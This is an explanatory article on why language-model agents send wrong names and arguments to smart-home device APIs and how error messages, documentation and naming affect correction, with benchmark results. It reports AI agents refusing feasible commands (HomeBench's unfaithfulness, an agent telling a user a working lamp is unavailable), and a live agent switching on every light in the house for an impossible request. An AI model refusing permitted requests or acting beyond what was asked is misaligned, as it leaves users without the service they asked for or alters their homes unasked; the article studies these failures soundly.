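# Why language-model agents mis-call device APIs, and whether returned error messages let them correct the request

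## What happens when an agent's call to a device API fails?

A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model chooses an action, reads the result, and chooses again until it finishes the task or the program stops it. In a smart home, most of these actions are requests sent through a device API to equipment such as lamps, thermostats, televisions and washing machines. An API (application programming interface) is the set of names and formats that one piece of software uses to read data from another or send it commands. A device API covers the state and functions of a piece of equipment. Requests must use its names exactly, so one wrong word in the command field makes a request fail, even if a person would understand what was meant.

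Agents often get such names wrong, and many systems respond by returning the error message to the model and letting it try again. *SAGE* (Rivkin, Hogan and colleagues, 2023) raised the question of whether this works in smart homes, and reported that an agent could often correct its request once it had the text of the error. Its agent controls devices through SmartThings, Samsung's smart-home platform. The request "dim the living-room lamp to 50%" on that platform involves nearly every part of the mechanism.

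### From the sentence to the web request

The language model takes in and produces text, and has no connection to the lamp. Ordinary code around it, called the wrapper, turns some of that text into a request to the API and returns the outcome to the model. The developer gives the model a written list of tools, which are operations it may ask for, and a format for asking. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulated home for testing such agents. There, the format is a repeating cycle of a thought, the name of a tool, the inputs to that tool, and an observation. The model writes all of these except the observation, which comes from the wrapper and is more commonly called the tool result.

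The agent first has to work out which lamp the user means. An agent in SimuHome can call a tool that lists the devices in a room. SAGE can also compare the user's description with photographs of the devices in place. Either method gives the agent a device ID, a long string unique to that lamp. SAGE's agent then retrieves the documentation for the functions it needs and writes the request.

SmartThings' API follows the REST style, in which every device has its own web address and software reads or changes it with the web's standard verbs. According to SmartThings' *Control Devices*, an app sends a command as a POST, the verb for submitting data, to `/devices/{deviceId}/commands`, with an access token that identifies the app and a body such as this one.

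```json
{
  "commands": [
    {
      "component": "main",
      "capability": "switchLevel",
      "command": "setLevel",
      "arguments": [50]
    }
  ]
}
```

The notation is JSON, a plain-text format for named fields (in braces) and lists (in square brackets). `setLevel` is a command, a named operation on the device, and 50 is its argument, the value passed with it. Arguments come as a list because some commands take several and some, like `on` and `off`, take none.

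The server answers with a status code, a three-digit number that classifies the outcome. Codes in the 200s mean the server accepted the request, codes in the 400s indicate a problem with the request, and codes in the 500s indicate a problem on the server's side. A correct lamp request gets a 200 and the word ACCEPTED, which means only that SmartThings has received the command and will attempt it. The lamp changes later, and an app that needs confirmation has to subscribe to a separate event.

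### Two sets of names for one lamp

An agent can pick a wrong name for any field in that request, so the naming scheme matters. In SmartThings, a device has one or more components. A lamp usually has just `main`, but a refrigerator may have separate components for the fridge and the freezer. Each component has capabilities, which SmartThings' *Capabilities* defines as bundles of attributes and commands. An attribute is a named piece of state that software can read, such as the lamp's current level. Some capabilities have attributes but no commands. For example, software can read a thermometer but can't set anything on it.

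The definitions also give each argument a type (such as a whole number, string or list) and often a limit. In the example definition for a lamp's colour temperature, the command `setColorTemperature` takes a whole number from 2600 to 9000, and the platform rejects anything outside that range. `setLevel` takes a number from 0 to 100.

Matter, a cross-manufacturer industry standard, represents the same lamp differently. In the Matter Handbook's *Device Data Model*, a device consists of nodes (units that a network can address), a node has endpoints, an endpoint has clusters, and a cluster has attributes and commands. A power strip might have one endpoint per socket. Dimming belongs to the Level Control cluster. SmartThings' *LevelControl* lists `CurrentLevel` as the attribute and `MoveToLevel` as the basic command, with fields for the level, a transition time and two sets of options.

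| | SmartThings | Matter |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the device | component `main` | endpoint, by number |
| Group of functions | capability `switchLevel` | cluster `LevelControl` |
| State that software can read | attribute `level` | attribute `CurrentLevel` |
| Operation | command `setLevel` | command `MoveToLevel` |
| Value for 50% | 50 | about 127 |

The last row comes from a difference in scale. SmartThings measures brightness in percent, while the dimmable lights in SimuHome, which follows Matter, use a scale from 0 to 254. If a user asked for 50% and the agent sent 50, the lamp would be set to about a fifth of full brightness. Platforms do some of this conversion themselves. For lamps that use Zigbee, another wireless standard, the software in SmartThings' *Switch Level* turns `setLevel` into a move-to-level command on the lamp's level control cluster, and converts the 0–254 level the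 lamp reports to 0–100. The right name therefore depends on which layer the agent is addressing.

### A wrong name and a second attempt

Suppose the model fills in everything correctly except the command. It writes `setBrightness`, but the `switchLevel` capability has no command of that name. The guess is sensible, since people talk about a lamp's brightness and SmartThings has commands named the same way, such as `setColor`.

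People make the same kind of guess. The forum user jla, in *SmartThings API Rest SPi Mode windfree AC*, wanted to switch on the ionizer of a Samsung air conditioner, found a capability called `custom.spiMode`, and sent it the command `setSpiMode`. The server replied with status code 422, "Unprocessable Entity", and a JSON body with a general complaint that the request was malformed and a more specific entry underneath. A reply to the lamp request might contain an entry like this one, which is illustrative and follows the pattern of jla's:

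```json
{
  "code": "NotValidValue",
  "target": "[0].command",
  "message": "setBrightness is not a valid value."
}
```

The `target` field locates the fault. `[0]` is the first command in the list, counting from zero, and `.command` is the field within it. The device ID, the component and the argument therefore did not trigger this entry. The entry doesn't include the correct name, `setLevel`, so the model has to get it from documentation it already has, a new lookup, or its training.

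In the wrapper, a reply like this commonly raises an exception, a signal that interrupts the program when something goes wrong. If no code catches the exception, the program stops and the user gets nothing or a generic apology. If the wrapper catches it, the developer can have it copy the exception's message into the tool result. That message is the error text, and it doesn't always come from the device's API. For example, SAGE has a tool that lets the agent write and test small programs for monitoring devices, and there the error text comes from the programming language.

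Home Assistant, an open-source home automation platform, handles failures the same way in its interface for language models. When a tool raises the platform's standard exception, Home Assistant catches it and returns a tool result that names the exception and carries an error flag. Developers can instead return a failure with their own wording, such as the documentation's example, "Calendar not found". Home Assistant also checks the model's arguments against the types the tool declares, so a bad argument can fail before any request is sent outside the home.

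The program now calls the model again with the user's sentence, the tool descriptions, the request containing `setBrightness`, and the error text. If all goes well, the model writes the same request with `setLevel` in the command field, the server returns 200, and the agent tells the user that it has dimmed the lamp.

Wrong arguments go through the same steps. In a SmartThings forum thread, *What does "invalid NUMBER type" mean?*, a user trying to set a light's level got a 422 error with the message "invalid NUMBER type" and the target `[0].arguments.[0]`. Another user explained that the fix was to leave out the argument's name and send only the number. Later in the thread, someone got a 422 after sending the level as a nested object with a unit and a value, which is the format the API uses to report a lamp's level. Sending only the number worked there too. In both cases the message correctly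 located the fault but left a human programmer unsure what to change.

### The loop, and how long a correction lasts

In outline the whole procedure is short:

```
messages = [instructions, tool descriptions, user's sentence]

repeat at most 10 times:
    reply = model(messages)
    add reply to messages
    if reply asks for no tool:
        give reply to the user and stop
    try:
        result = send_to_device_api(reply.request)
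    if an exception occurs:
        result = text of the exception
    add result to messages

tell the user that the request did not succeed
```

The limit of ten comes from Home Assistant's sample code. It counts every round of the loop, whether its calls succeed or fail, so a job that needs eight successful calls has little room for mistakes. The last line of the outline is an addition. The sample has no separate branch for running out of rounds and passes the final entry of its conversation log to the user as the answer. Without a limit, a model that kept writing `setBrightness` would keep the loop running indefinitely.

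One error in a lamp request adds one more call to the model, and a user may notice the delay. In SimuHome, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (2025) took 22.9 seconds on average to finish an explicit, feasible device command. GPT-5.1, which reasons at length before acting, took 78.6 seconds.

Nothing in this loop changes the model's weights, the numbers that training fixed and that determine what the model writes for a given input. Only the input changes. SAGE's published algorithm makes this easy to see. Before each decision the program builds a prompt by joining the task description, the tool instructions, the format rules, the current input and a history *H*. After each tool call it extends the history:

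*H* ← *H* + [(tool, argument, output)]

This line adds the failed request and its error text to the prompt, and only this addition makes the next request different. When the agent finishes, the algorithm resets *H* to an empty list.

SAGE also nests its agents. A top-level agent passes "dim the lamp" to a device agent with its own history and receives only that agent's final output. The top-level agent therefore never sees the error text unless the device agent includes it in that output, and the device agent loses its history once it has dimmed the lamp. If the user asks for the bedroom lamp a minute later, the same model starts from a prompt that doesn't include the correction and may well write `setBrightness` again. SAGE does have a long-term memory, but it stores users' requests and responses to learn their preferences, not corrections to API calls. A developer who wants a correction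 to last has to put it somewhere the program will read again, such as the tool description.

### Errors that call for a different next step

Trying again was right for the lamp because a different request could succeed. When an error is fixable in this way, the agent should change something and resend. Google's *API Error Code Reference*, which covers the company's API for thermostats, cameras and doorbells, lists many fixable errors with advice for each. For example, a thermostat rejects a target range whose cooling temperature is not above its heating temperature, so the agent has to send different numbers. Sometimes the request is fine but comes too early. Some thermostats do not allow a change to their energy-saving mode while they are off, so the agent has to switch the thermostat to heating or cooling and then resend the original command.

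The right response to a transient error is to wait and send the same request again. Google's API returns code 429 when a developer has used up a quota of calls, and the advice is to resubmit once the quota period has passed. Matter has a status code, Busy, for a device that is still processing another action. The wrapper can wait and resend without involving the model. If the model changes the request after a 429, it may break one that was already correct.

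When an error is permanent, the agent should stop and tell the user. Google's example is a fan command sent to a thermostat that has no fan, which will fail however the request is worded. Missing permissions are also permanent, at least for the agent, because it cannot fix them by rewriting its request. For codes 401 and 403, SmartThings' *Troubleshooting Errors* advises checking that the app has asked for the right permissions and that the user has granted them, which a person can do in a minute.

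The status code alone is a poor guide to what the agent should do next. Google returns 504, the code for an expired deadline, both when a video connection times out and when a camera image has expired, which happens 30 seconds after the event. Google advises retrying the first request, but resending the second will never work. FAILED_PRECONDITION covers both a thermostat that must first leave its off mode and a thermostat that has no fan. Even "Permission denied" can mean, for a live video stream, that the request contains a wrong audio setting, which the agent could fix.

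Matter's codes distinguish the causes more finely. matter.js' *Status Code*, which reproduces the specification's definitions, has separate entries for an unsupported endpoint, cluster, command and attribute, for a value out of range, and for a sender without authorization. The definition for an unsupported command specifies that the device has not carried it out, so a second attempt starts from the same state. But this code, too, can mean either that a lamp's dimming command has another name or that the lamp cannot dim.

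jla's air conditioner is a case in point. The reply marked `setSpiMode` as an invalid value, which looks like a misspelling and invites another guess. A respondent in the thread first suspected a wrong command name as well, and then learned that the capability exists only to display the ionizer's state. It has no command for changing it, so an agent could have gone through `setSpi`, `spiOn` and `enableSpi` until it reached its cap, with a fresh 422 each time. Much later a post in the same thread gave a way to switch the ionizer after all, through a different capability called `execute` that passes a raw option string to the machine. The error was permanent for every request to `custom.spiMode` and fixable for anyone who knew about `execute`, and the error text gave no hint of either.

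## Which mistakes do agents make in device calls, and how common are they?

A server can easily detect wrong command names, such as `setBrightness` and `setSpiMode`, because it has a list of the right ones. Many other mistakes are harder to detect. The server checks a request against its definitions of the device but has no access to what the user asked for, so it will accept a well-formed request to dim the wrong lamp. The agent then gets no error message and has no reason to try again.

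| Mistake | Example | Can the server detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong command or attribute name | `setBrightness` instead of `setLevel` | Yes |
| Missing or surplus argument | A mode for a water heater, but no temperature | Yes if one is missing; some APIs ignore extras |
| Wrong type, or value out of range | The text `"50"` instead of the number 50; 35°C for an air conditioner with a maximum of 30 | Yes, if the API declares types and limits |
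| Wrong unit or scale | 50 for "50%" on a scale from 0 to 254 | Not if the number is within range |
| Wrong component | The freezer's temperature instead of the refrigerator's | Only if that component lacks the function |
| Wrong order | A fan's speed before its power | Only if the device enforces the order |
| Non-existent device | An air purifier in a storeroom that has none | Yes, unless the agent picks a real device instead |
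| Unparseable output | A JSON object without its closing brace | No, but the wrapper can |
| Valid call with the wrong effect | Volume 20 when the request works out at 25 | No |
| No call at all | The agent tells the user that a working lamp is unavailable | No |

One simple mistake is leaving out required arguments. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, has 1,100 tasks in simulated homes. In one task, the agent was asked to start a bathroom water heater. It found the right heater and looked up its `start_heating` command, which needs a mode, a quantity of water and a temperature, but it sent only the mode. The simulator rejected the call with a missing-argument error, and the run ended with nothing changed.

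When a device has several components, a small difference between two wrong requests decides whether the agent gets an error. In the same simulator, a ceiling fan with a built-in light has two components, so the command for the light is `light.turn_on`. The simulator rejects plain `turn_on` because that command does not exist on this device. But `fan.turn_on` does exist, so an agent that picks the wrong component starts the fan and gets a success message.

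Commands sent in the wrong order can also fail either with an error or silently. Google's thermostats, for example, reject some commands while they are off. In SMH-Bench's published fan definition, `fan.set_speed_level` only overwrites the stored speed. If an agent sets the speed to high without turning the fan on, it gets a success message but the fan does not spin. The benchmark therefore instructs the agent to send the power-on command first.

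Calling a device that doesn't exist normally returns an error, as it would for the small model in *Trail* (2026) that called an air conditioner in a bedroom without one. An agent that can't find the right device may instead call a real one that seems close enough, which wouldn't trigger that error because the device exists.

Studies group these mistakes differently, so their percentages are hard to compare. Seo and colleagues, for instance, count a wrong device, a wrong command and a missing step together as device-control errors. A mistake's share of failures also doesn't measure how often the agent fails.

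### SAGE: mistakes that survived the error text

The most detailed counts come from three studies of older models, and only SAGE has a correction loop on a real device API. To test SAGE, Rivkin and colleagues set up a home with SmartThings devices (two televisions, a refrigerator, a dishwasher and four lights), saved the devices' states, and ran 50 tasks on the saved copy. Each test sets the starting state, gives the agent a request, and checks the state afterwards. If the request is a question, a language model checks whether the answer contains a specific fact.

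Most of the tasks are harder than a simple command such as dimming a lamp. In some, the user makes a vague request or one that depends on their preferences. In others, the user describes a device by its surroundings, gives the agent a condition to monitor, or puts several instructions in one sentence. The agent couldn't ask the user for clarification, because the researchers had switched off that tool to automate the tests.

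Rivkin and colleagues ran every task three times with each of five models. SAGE succeeded 75% of the time with GPT-4, compared with about 30% for earlier designs based on language models. To analyse failures, they took the tasks that a model had failed in all three runs and recorded the first mistake in each run. The table shows the percentage of each model's analysed failures that fell into each category. The number of analysed failures is in brackets, and some of the smaller categories are combined.

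| First mistake | GPT-4 (9) | GPT-4 Turbo (51) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (96) | Lemur (111) | Claude 2.1 (141) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in the wrong format | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 35 |
| Misunderstood request | 67 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong plan or skipped step | 0 | 8 | 37 | 53 | 2 |
| Wrong tool | 0 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 37 |
| Wrong input to a tool | 0 | 18 | 27 | 24 | 15 |
| Wrong attribute, command or component in the API request | 33 | 51 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
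| Other | 0 | 6 | 12 | 20 | 9 |

GPT-4's column covers only nine failures, from three tasks that each failed three times, so the 33% represents three failures. In all three, the agent used the wrong component of a device, so they most likely come from a single task that failed the same way every time. The analysis also leaves out most of GPT-4's failures. A success rate of 75% over 150 runs implies about 37 failed runs, and about 28 of those were on tasks that GPT-4 completed at least once.

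GPT-4 Turbo's column is more informative because it covers 17 tasks. API requests account for 51% of the failures and wrong inputs to tools for another 18%. Rivkin and colleagues report that this model most often failed to write a request that the SmartThings API would accept, and that it had trouble with argument types, components and capabilities.

The analysis counts only the first mistake. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Lemur, an open-source model, had usually gone wrong before the API request mattered, so their zeros do not mean that they wrote better requests. Lemur often left a necessary step out of its plan, such as finding out which device the user meant. It also needed several rounds of trial and error to find the right API calls, so it made API mistakes that don't appear in its column. Claude 2.1 often chose the wrong tool or ignored the required reply format.

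SAGE returned exception text to the agent during these tests, so a run could still count as a success if GPT-4 wrote a wrong attribute name, read the exception and fixed the name. The table therefore counts only the mistakes that remained after the agent had a chance to correct them. It doesn't show how many requests were wrong at the first attempt, or what share of those the agent fixed.

### HomeBench: one attempt, no error text

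*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring first attempts. It contains 100 simulated homes, each with at least 47 devices, and more than 170,000 generated instructions. The model's prompt lists the state of every device and every available command. The model gets one attempt and no error text. It answers with calls such as `master_bedroom.light.set_brightness(50)`, or with `error_input` if the home cannot do what the user asked.

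GPT-4o got 67% of the 17,366 test instructions right when the prompt included four worked examples. It correctly handled 74% of feasible commands to a single device, 46% of feasible commands to several devices, and 23% of instructions that mixed feasible and impossible parts.

Li and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's failures into three types. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one instruction can produce several errors.

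- In-context attention errors (43%) occur when the model overlooks information in its prompt. For example, a media player was at volume 28, the correct new volume was 25, and GPT-4o set it to 20. The category also includes calls to devices that the home doesn't have.
- Key errors (34%) are answers that depart from the required format.
- Unfaithfulness (28%) means that the model refuses a feasible command. In one case a user asked for a bedroom light at 50%, and GPT-4o answered `error_input`, apparently because the light was off.

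The proportions are quite different for feasible commands to a single device, the closest match to "dim the living-room lamp to 50%". GPT-4o failed 1,593 of these 6,187 instructions. It refused 805 (13% of all 6,187), broke the format in 668 (11%) and made an attention error in only 120 (2%).

Returning error text would not have helped with the refusals, since there was no call to reject. The format errors are harder to interpret. In the published example, GPT-4o's `set_mode("fan_only")` differed from the expected `set_mode(fan_only)` only in its quotation marks, and an ordinary wrapper might well accept both. If many of the 668 are like this, HomeBench overstates how often GPT-4o's calls would fail in a real home.

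When the user gave an impossible instruction for a single device, GPT-4o sent a call anyway in 873 of 6,765 cases, or 13%. One instruction was to switch the storeroom's air purifier to strong mode, but the storeroom had none. A real server would reject a call to a nonexistent device, so an error message could at least have stopped the agent from reporting success.

Li and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on their dataset. It outperformed GPT-4o on every type of instruction but still got fewer than 70% of the feasible multi-device and mixed instructions right, mainly because of attention errors and refusals.

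### ToolScan: the same mistakes outside the home

Kokane, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ToolScan*, studied tool calls in general, using 150 requests about subjects such as films, patents and travel. None of the tools controls a household device. They distinguish seven types of error:

- too few calls to complete the request
- a wrong argument value, which includes leaving out a required argument
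- an invented argument name
- a wrong argument type, such as the text `"True"` instead of the logical value `True`
- an exact repeat of an earlier call
- an invented function name
- an invalid format

Before a call runs, ToolScan checks its format, function name, argument names and argument types, and reports any fault to the model. A device server and its wrapper can check roughly the same things. A plausible but wrong value passes these checks. For example, when a user asked for jokes about food, GPT-3.5 requested the category `workplace`.

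GPT-4 completed 73% of the requests. ToolScan gives a separate score for each error type, and a higher score means fewer errors. GPT-4 scored 100% for format and for avoiding repeats, and 93% or 94% for function names, argument names, types and values. Its lowest score was 84%, for making enough calls. These scores may be slightly too high, because the formula divides the number of errors by the number of steps allowed, which can exceed the number of calls made.

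Weaker models made far more errors that a server can detect. Llama 3 8B scored 42% on argument names and 49% on types, and completed 27% of the requests. The two versions of xLAM, a model trained for calling functions, scored between 86% and 95% on names and types. The most common error across models was making too few calls. GPT models, for instance, would answer only the first part of a request. A device agent making the same error would dim the lamp but not close the blinds.

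*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agents' failures, compares ToolScan's list with a four-part scheme for tools that use REST APIs. The scheme includes misinterpreting the result of a call, a category that ToolScan lacks. An agent would make this mistake if it took SmartThings' ACCEPTED as proof that the lamp had already changed.

### Measurements from 2026

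The models in these three studies date from 2023 to early 2025. In a more recent study, *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models inside Wactorz, an open-source home-automation system in actual use. They used the device lists of two real Home Assistant installations, one in a household and one in an office.

Wactorz uses a language model for five jobs: sorting incoming requests, classifying requests about Home Assistant itself, turning direct commands into device calls, planning automations, and writing Python code for them. For a direct command, the prompt lists every device in the building and runs to about 28,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model has to return exactly the right set of calls, so one extra action counts as a failure. If the building lacks the device, the right answer is an empty list. The percentages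 here cover seven of the nine models and are first-attempt results, because each model answered once.

| Model | Sorting requests | Home Assistant requests | Device calls | Planning | Writing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94 | 93 | 99 | 84 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 82 | 94 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92 | 96 | 95 | 88 | 80 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 86 | 89 | 96 | 76 | 84 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 83 | 89 | 56 | 46 | 34 |
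| Qwen3.5 4B | 92 | 93 | 51 | 52 | 38 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 61 | 79 | 62 | 30 | 36 |

Claude Sonnet 5 got 115 of the 116 device-call cases right. Gemma 4 26B, which can run on a computer in the building, got 110. Sonnet was the correct model in all five cases where only one was right, but the gap may still be due to chance (p = 0.062).

Small models did much worse, and in opposite ways. In 39 of the 116 cases, the building did not have the requested device. Gemma 4 E2B sent a call anyway in 87% of these, while Qwen3.5 4B returned an empty list for 56 of the 77 feasible requests. The even smaller Qwen3.5 0.8B returned an empty list every time, so it never acted on a missing device but also never carried out a command.

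The models sent 70 calls in response to impossible requests. Of these, 53 named a real device in the building, so Home Assistant would not reject them as calls to an unknown device. The other 17 named something that was not on the list.

Code-writing mistakes were concentrated in a few of Wactorz's own functions, such as those for subscribing to messages and collecting readings over a period. Gemma 4 26B matched the Claude models on ordinary Python tasks but did worse than them on these functions, though each group of tasks contains only three to seven cases.

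Kasnesis and colleagues then sent 46 requests to the live system in one of the buildings, and one person judged the results. With Claude Sonnet 5 used for every job, 25 of 26 direct requests and 15 of 20 automations succeeded. Sonnet had never acted on an impossible request in the offline test, but in the live test a user asked for the living-room lights to come on when the living-room door opened. The room had no door sensor, and the system switched on every light in the house.

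Two other automations failed even though the generated code was correct. Wactorz's function for collecting readings returned an empty set on every call, so the programs kept reading zero and raised no error.

*SMH-Bench* tested 13 models in larger homes, with up to 135 devices, in two modes. In the direct mode, the model sees every device's state and commands and answers once. In the interactive mode, it starts with a list of rooms and devices, looks up details with tools, and reads the result of each call. The model is also told to correct a rejected call and retry. In this mode, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 both completed 94% of commands with a single aim, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 93%. Scheduled and conditional automations were much harder. Gemini completed 64% of them, GPT-5.4 49% and Claude 69%.

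The benchmark also classifies the errors behind four models' failed tasks. The table shows the faulty calls and replies, with the direct mode before the slash and the interactive mode after it. A dash means none are listed.

| Error | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing argument | 2 / 33 | 2 / 56 | 2 / 9 | – / 16 |
| Empty value (`None`) in an argument | – / 32 | 33 / 8 | – / – | – / 6 |
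| Wrong argument name | – / – | – / – | – / – | 73 / – |
| Whole number instead of text | – / – | – / – | – / – | – / 11 |
| Other faulty call | – / 3 | – / 3 | – / 4 | 24 / 5 |
| Unparseable reply or failed request to the model | 1 / – | 58 / – | 2 / – | 24 / – |

In the interactive mode, faulty calls made up about 48% of the classified errors for both Gemini and Claude, 15% for DeepSeek and 7% for GPT-5.4. They were uncommon across all 1,100 tasks. Gemini's 68 faulty calls affected at most 6% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4's 13 about 1%. As with SAGE, these counts cover only tasks that failed even though the agent could read the error and try again, so they exclude faulty calls that an agent corrected before completing a task.

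In the interactive mode, the most common error for three of the four models was a required change that never happened. It accounted for 58% of GPT-5.4's errors. This can happen because a call was rejected, as with the water heater, or because the agent never sent one. The counts don't separate these cases, so they don't show how many of the failures came with error text.

Missing arguments rose from 2 with the direct prompt to 33 in the interactive mode for Gemini, and from 2 to 56 for Claude. One likely reason is that the direct prompt contains every command's arguments, while the interactive agent has to look them up. The interactive agent also calls tools for searching and for creating automations, and mistakes in those calls may be part of the increase.

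DeepSeek's 73 wrong argument names all come from the direct mode, and the benchmark's prompt may have caused some of them. The prompt's worked example passes an argument named `temperature` to the command `set_target_temperature`, but the published definition of an air conditioner names that argument `target_temperature`. The other three models received the same prompt template and have no errors of this type in the counts.

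## Why do models get names and arguments wrong, and how much do documentation and format constraints help?

A model may sensibly guess that a function is called `setBrightness`, and the call fails only because the API's developers chose another name. A language model writes by repeatedly picking a likely next token, so when its prompt doesn't indicate the right name, it tends to write the one that was most common in similar code in its training data. Vendors use different names for the same function, so the most common name is often wrong for a particular device.

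Models can get names and arguments wrong even when they have seen the right documentation in training. SmartThings publishes its API online with code examples, so the models behind SAGE probably had some knowledge of it. Rivkin and colleagues still found that models often failed to use such APIs because of small errors, such as forgetting the exact name of an attribute. The problem extends beyond smart homes. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) lists calls to nonexistent tools and calls with undeclared arguments among the most frequently reported failures of tool-calling systems in production.

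### Familiar names and local names

If models fall back on familiar names, they should make fewer mistakes when a tool has the name they would have picked. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* with four small open models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, using general tools rather than household devices.

Their method, PA-Tool, shows the model a description of a tool and asks for a name, 32 times over, with some randomness. For each suggested name *s*ᵢ it then counts how many of the other suggestions are nearly the same:

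φ(*s*ᵢ) = the number of other suggestions *s*ⱼ with *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ) ≤ τ

Here *d* is the number of single-character changes that turn one name into the other, and τ is 20% of the length of the longest suggestion. If the longest suggestion has 15 characters, names up to three changes apart count as similar. The suggestion that is similar to the most others becomes the tool's new name, on the theory that a tight cluster reflects a pattern the model saw often in training.

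With PA-Tool's names, calls to plausible but nonexistent tools fell by 80%. On one benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B chose the right tool 68.6% of the time, up from 58.1%. The models had not changed, so the names must account for the difference. But the new names may also have been clearer, and clarity alone seems to help. When two annotators renamed the tools by hand, Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.3% at telling similar tools apart, compared with 70.4% with PA-Tool's names and 61.5% with the original names.

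The gains for arguments were much smaller, at most 4.3 percentage points. A smart-home developer could still use the idea with little effort, by showing the model a command called `setBrightness` and having the wrapper translate it to `setLevel`.

Some names can't be familiar to any model because they exist in only one building. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a simulated factory where a user asked about defects at the bonding station. The model, Qwen3-32B, searched for a station called `BOND-1`, but the factory called it `S4`. In an experiment with 72 tool calls, the model invented 43% of such identifiers when the arguments were free text. SAGE's agent has to look up SmartThings device IDs because they are just as impossible to guess.

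There is only weak evidence that poor naming by vendors makes these errors worse. *Assessing the Linguistic Quality of REST APIs for IoT Applications* (Palma, Olsson and colleagues, 2022) used software to check 1,102 web addresses from 19 APIs for connected devices, and found that most of the names followed good practice. Only 21 addresses contained a redundant verb such as "create", and four contained non-standard characters.

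The most common fault related to meaning was a mismatch between an address and its description, which the software found in 712 cases (65%), including 29 of Google Nest's 47 addresses. That total counts all 210 of Microsoft Azure's entries as faulty, although the paper's text describes the same entries as well documented. If the text is right, the share falls to 46%. The study was about human developers and didn't test a language model. In SmartThings, the command name is in the body of the request, so we can learn little from a survey of web addresses about names like `setLevel`.

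### Missing values and faulty documentation

A user who says "warm up the bedroom" hasn't given the temperature that the thermostat's command needs. In *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) studied how models of that period handled such gaps. Ten volunteers wrote 1,000 requests for 100 web APIs, and 56% of the faulty requests left out information that the API needed. The researchers then built a benchmark, NoisyToolBench, by deliberately introducing faults into 200 good requests.

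When key information was missing, GPT-4o asked the user the right question in 52% of cases, and o3-mini never did. A prompt that told the model to check for missing details before each call raised these figures to 90% and 78%. The share of correct calls rose from 48% to 58% for GPT-4o and from 16% to 54% for o3-mini.

Wang and colleagues attribute the invented values to the models' training in next-token prediction. They didn't test that explanation, and it seems incomplete, because the models could often detect a missing value but didn't check for one unless the prompt told them to.

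Rivkin and colleagues found that being able to question the user could make SAGE over-cautious, so they wrote its prompt to discourage this.

Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, tried to separate the causes by damaging one input at a time. They began with records of ToolLLaMA, a model trained to call web APIs, and sorted its mistakes with arguments into five kinds:

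- missing information, where the model omits an argument that the task needs
- redundant information, where it adds a valid argument that the user didn't ask for, such as a limit on the number of results
- a hallucinated name, where the tool has no argument of that name
- task deviation, where the value doesn't match what the user asked for
- specification mismatch, where the value has the wrong type, range or format

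The researchers collected 600 correct runs from each of four models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, ToolLLaMA-v2 and Qwen2.5-Plus). They altered the inputs in 15 ways, producing 9,000 altered runs per model, and compared the arguments with those in the correct runs. Six alterations changed the tool's documentation, four changed the user's request, and five changed the results that tools returned. The table shows the most notable failures.

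| Alteration | Kind of failure | Rate across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong argument types in the documentation | Specification mismatch | 20.5–24.0% |
| No descriptions of required arguments | Missing information | 5.3–22.2% |
| First or last value removed from the user's request | Task deviation | 41.7–58.8% |
| Tool results returned as broken JSON | Missing information | 1.7–9.5% |
| Any of the 15 | Hallucinated name | 0–3.7% |

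Wrong types in the documentation had the clearest link to specification mismatch, which no other alteration pushed above 7.4% in any model. If a lamp's documentation said that the brightness level was text, we should expect some models to send `"50"` instead of 50. Wrong types also led to task deviation, at rates between 14% and 49%.

Removing a value from the request was the most harmful change, because the models usually supplied one anyway. It did no harm when the rest of the request still implied the value, such as when the code "ja" was removed but the request still mentioned Japanese. Sometimes the models called another tool to find the missing value.

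The smaller figures are hard to interpret because the results don't include a rerun with unaltered inputs. GPT-3.5 Turbo's task deviation was between 18% and 22% under most of the milder changes, even when only the capitalisation style of the field names in a tool's result changed. Much of that may be ordinary variation between runs.

None of the 15 alterations had much effect on how often models hallucinated names, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that these errors come from the models' own limitations. That goes a little too far, since none of the alterations changed the names of the arguments. When Lee and colleagues did change names, models invented tool names much less often. The models may be at fault, but developers can still reduce such errors without changing the model.

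### Getting the right documentation into the prompt

When a model forgets a name, the obvious remedy is to put the correct one in the prompt, but Rivkin and colleagues didn't have room for the documentation when they built SAGE. The current states of their eight devices, written in JSON, already exceeded GPT-4's limit of 8,000 tokens, and the full documentation was far longer. Some devices also had custom functions with no online documentation, so software could learn about them only by querying the device's API.

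SAGE therefore plans first and retrieves documentation afterwards. To dim a lamp, it goes through these steps:

1. A planner, which is a single call to the language model, receives the request and a list of the home's devices, with a short description of each capability. It writes a plan whose steps name the devices and capabilities involved, here the lamp and `switchLevel`.
2. If the planner can't tell which lamp the user means, it lists several candidates and leaves the choice to SAGE's photograph tool.
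3. A retrieval tool fetches the detailed documentation for those capabilities only. It uses documentation collected from the web where that exists, and otherwise asks the device's API.
4. The device agent reads the documentation and writes the request, with `setLevel` now in its prompt.

The planner is separate partly to save money. The loop resends the device agent's prompt to the model every round, so including a long device list in it would be expensive. Documentation from the device often lacks explanations, but it contains the exact names of attributes, commands and arguments, which usually make the meaning clear enough.

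*Efficient On-Device Agents via Adaptive Context Management* (2025) describes one successor to this design. The agent receives only tool names and short descriptions until it chooses a tool, and then receives that tool's full definition.

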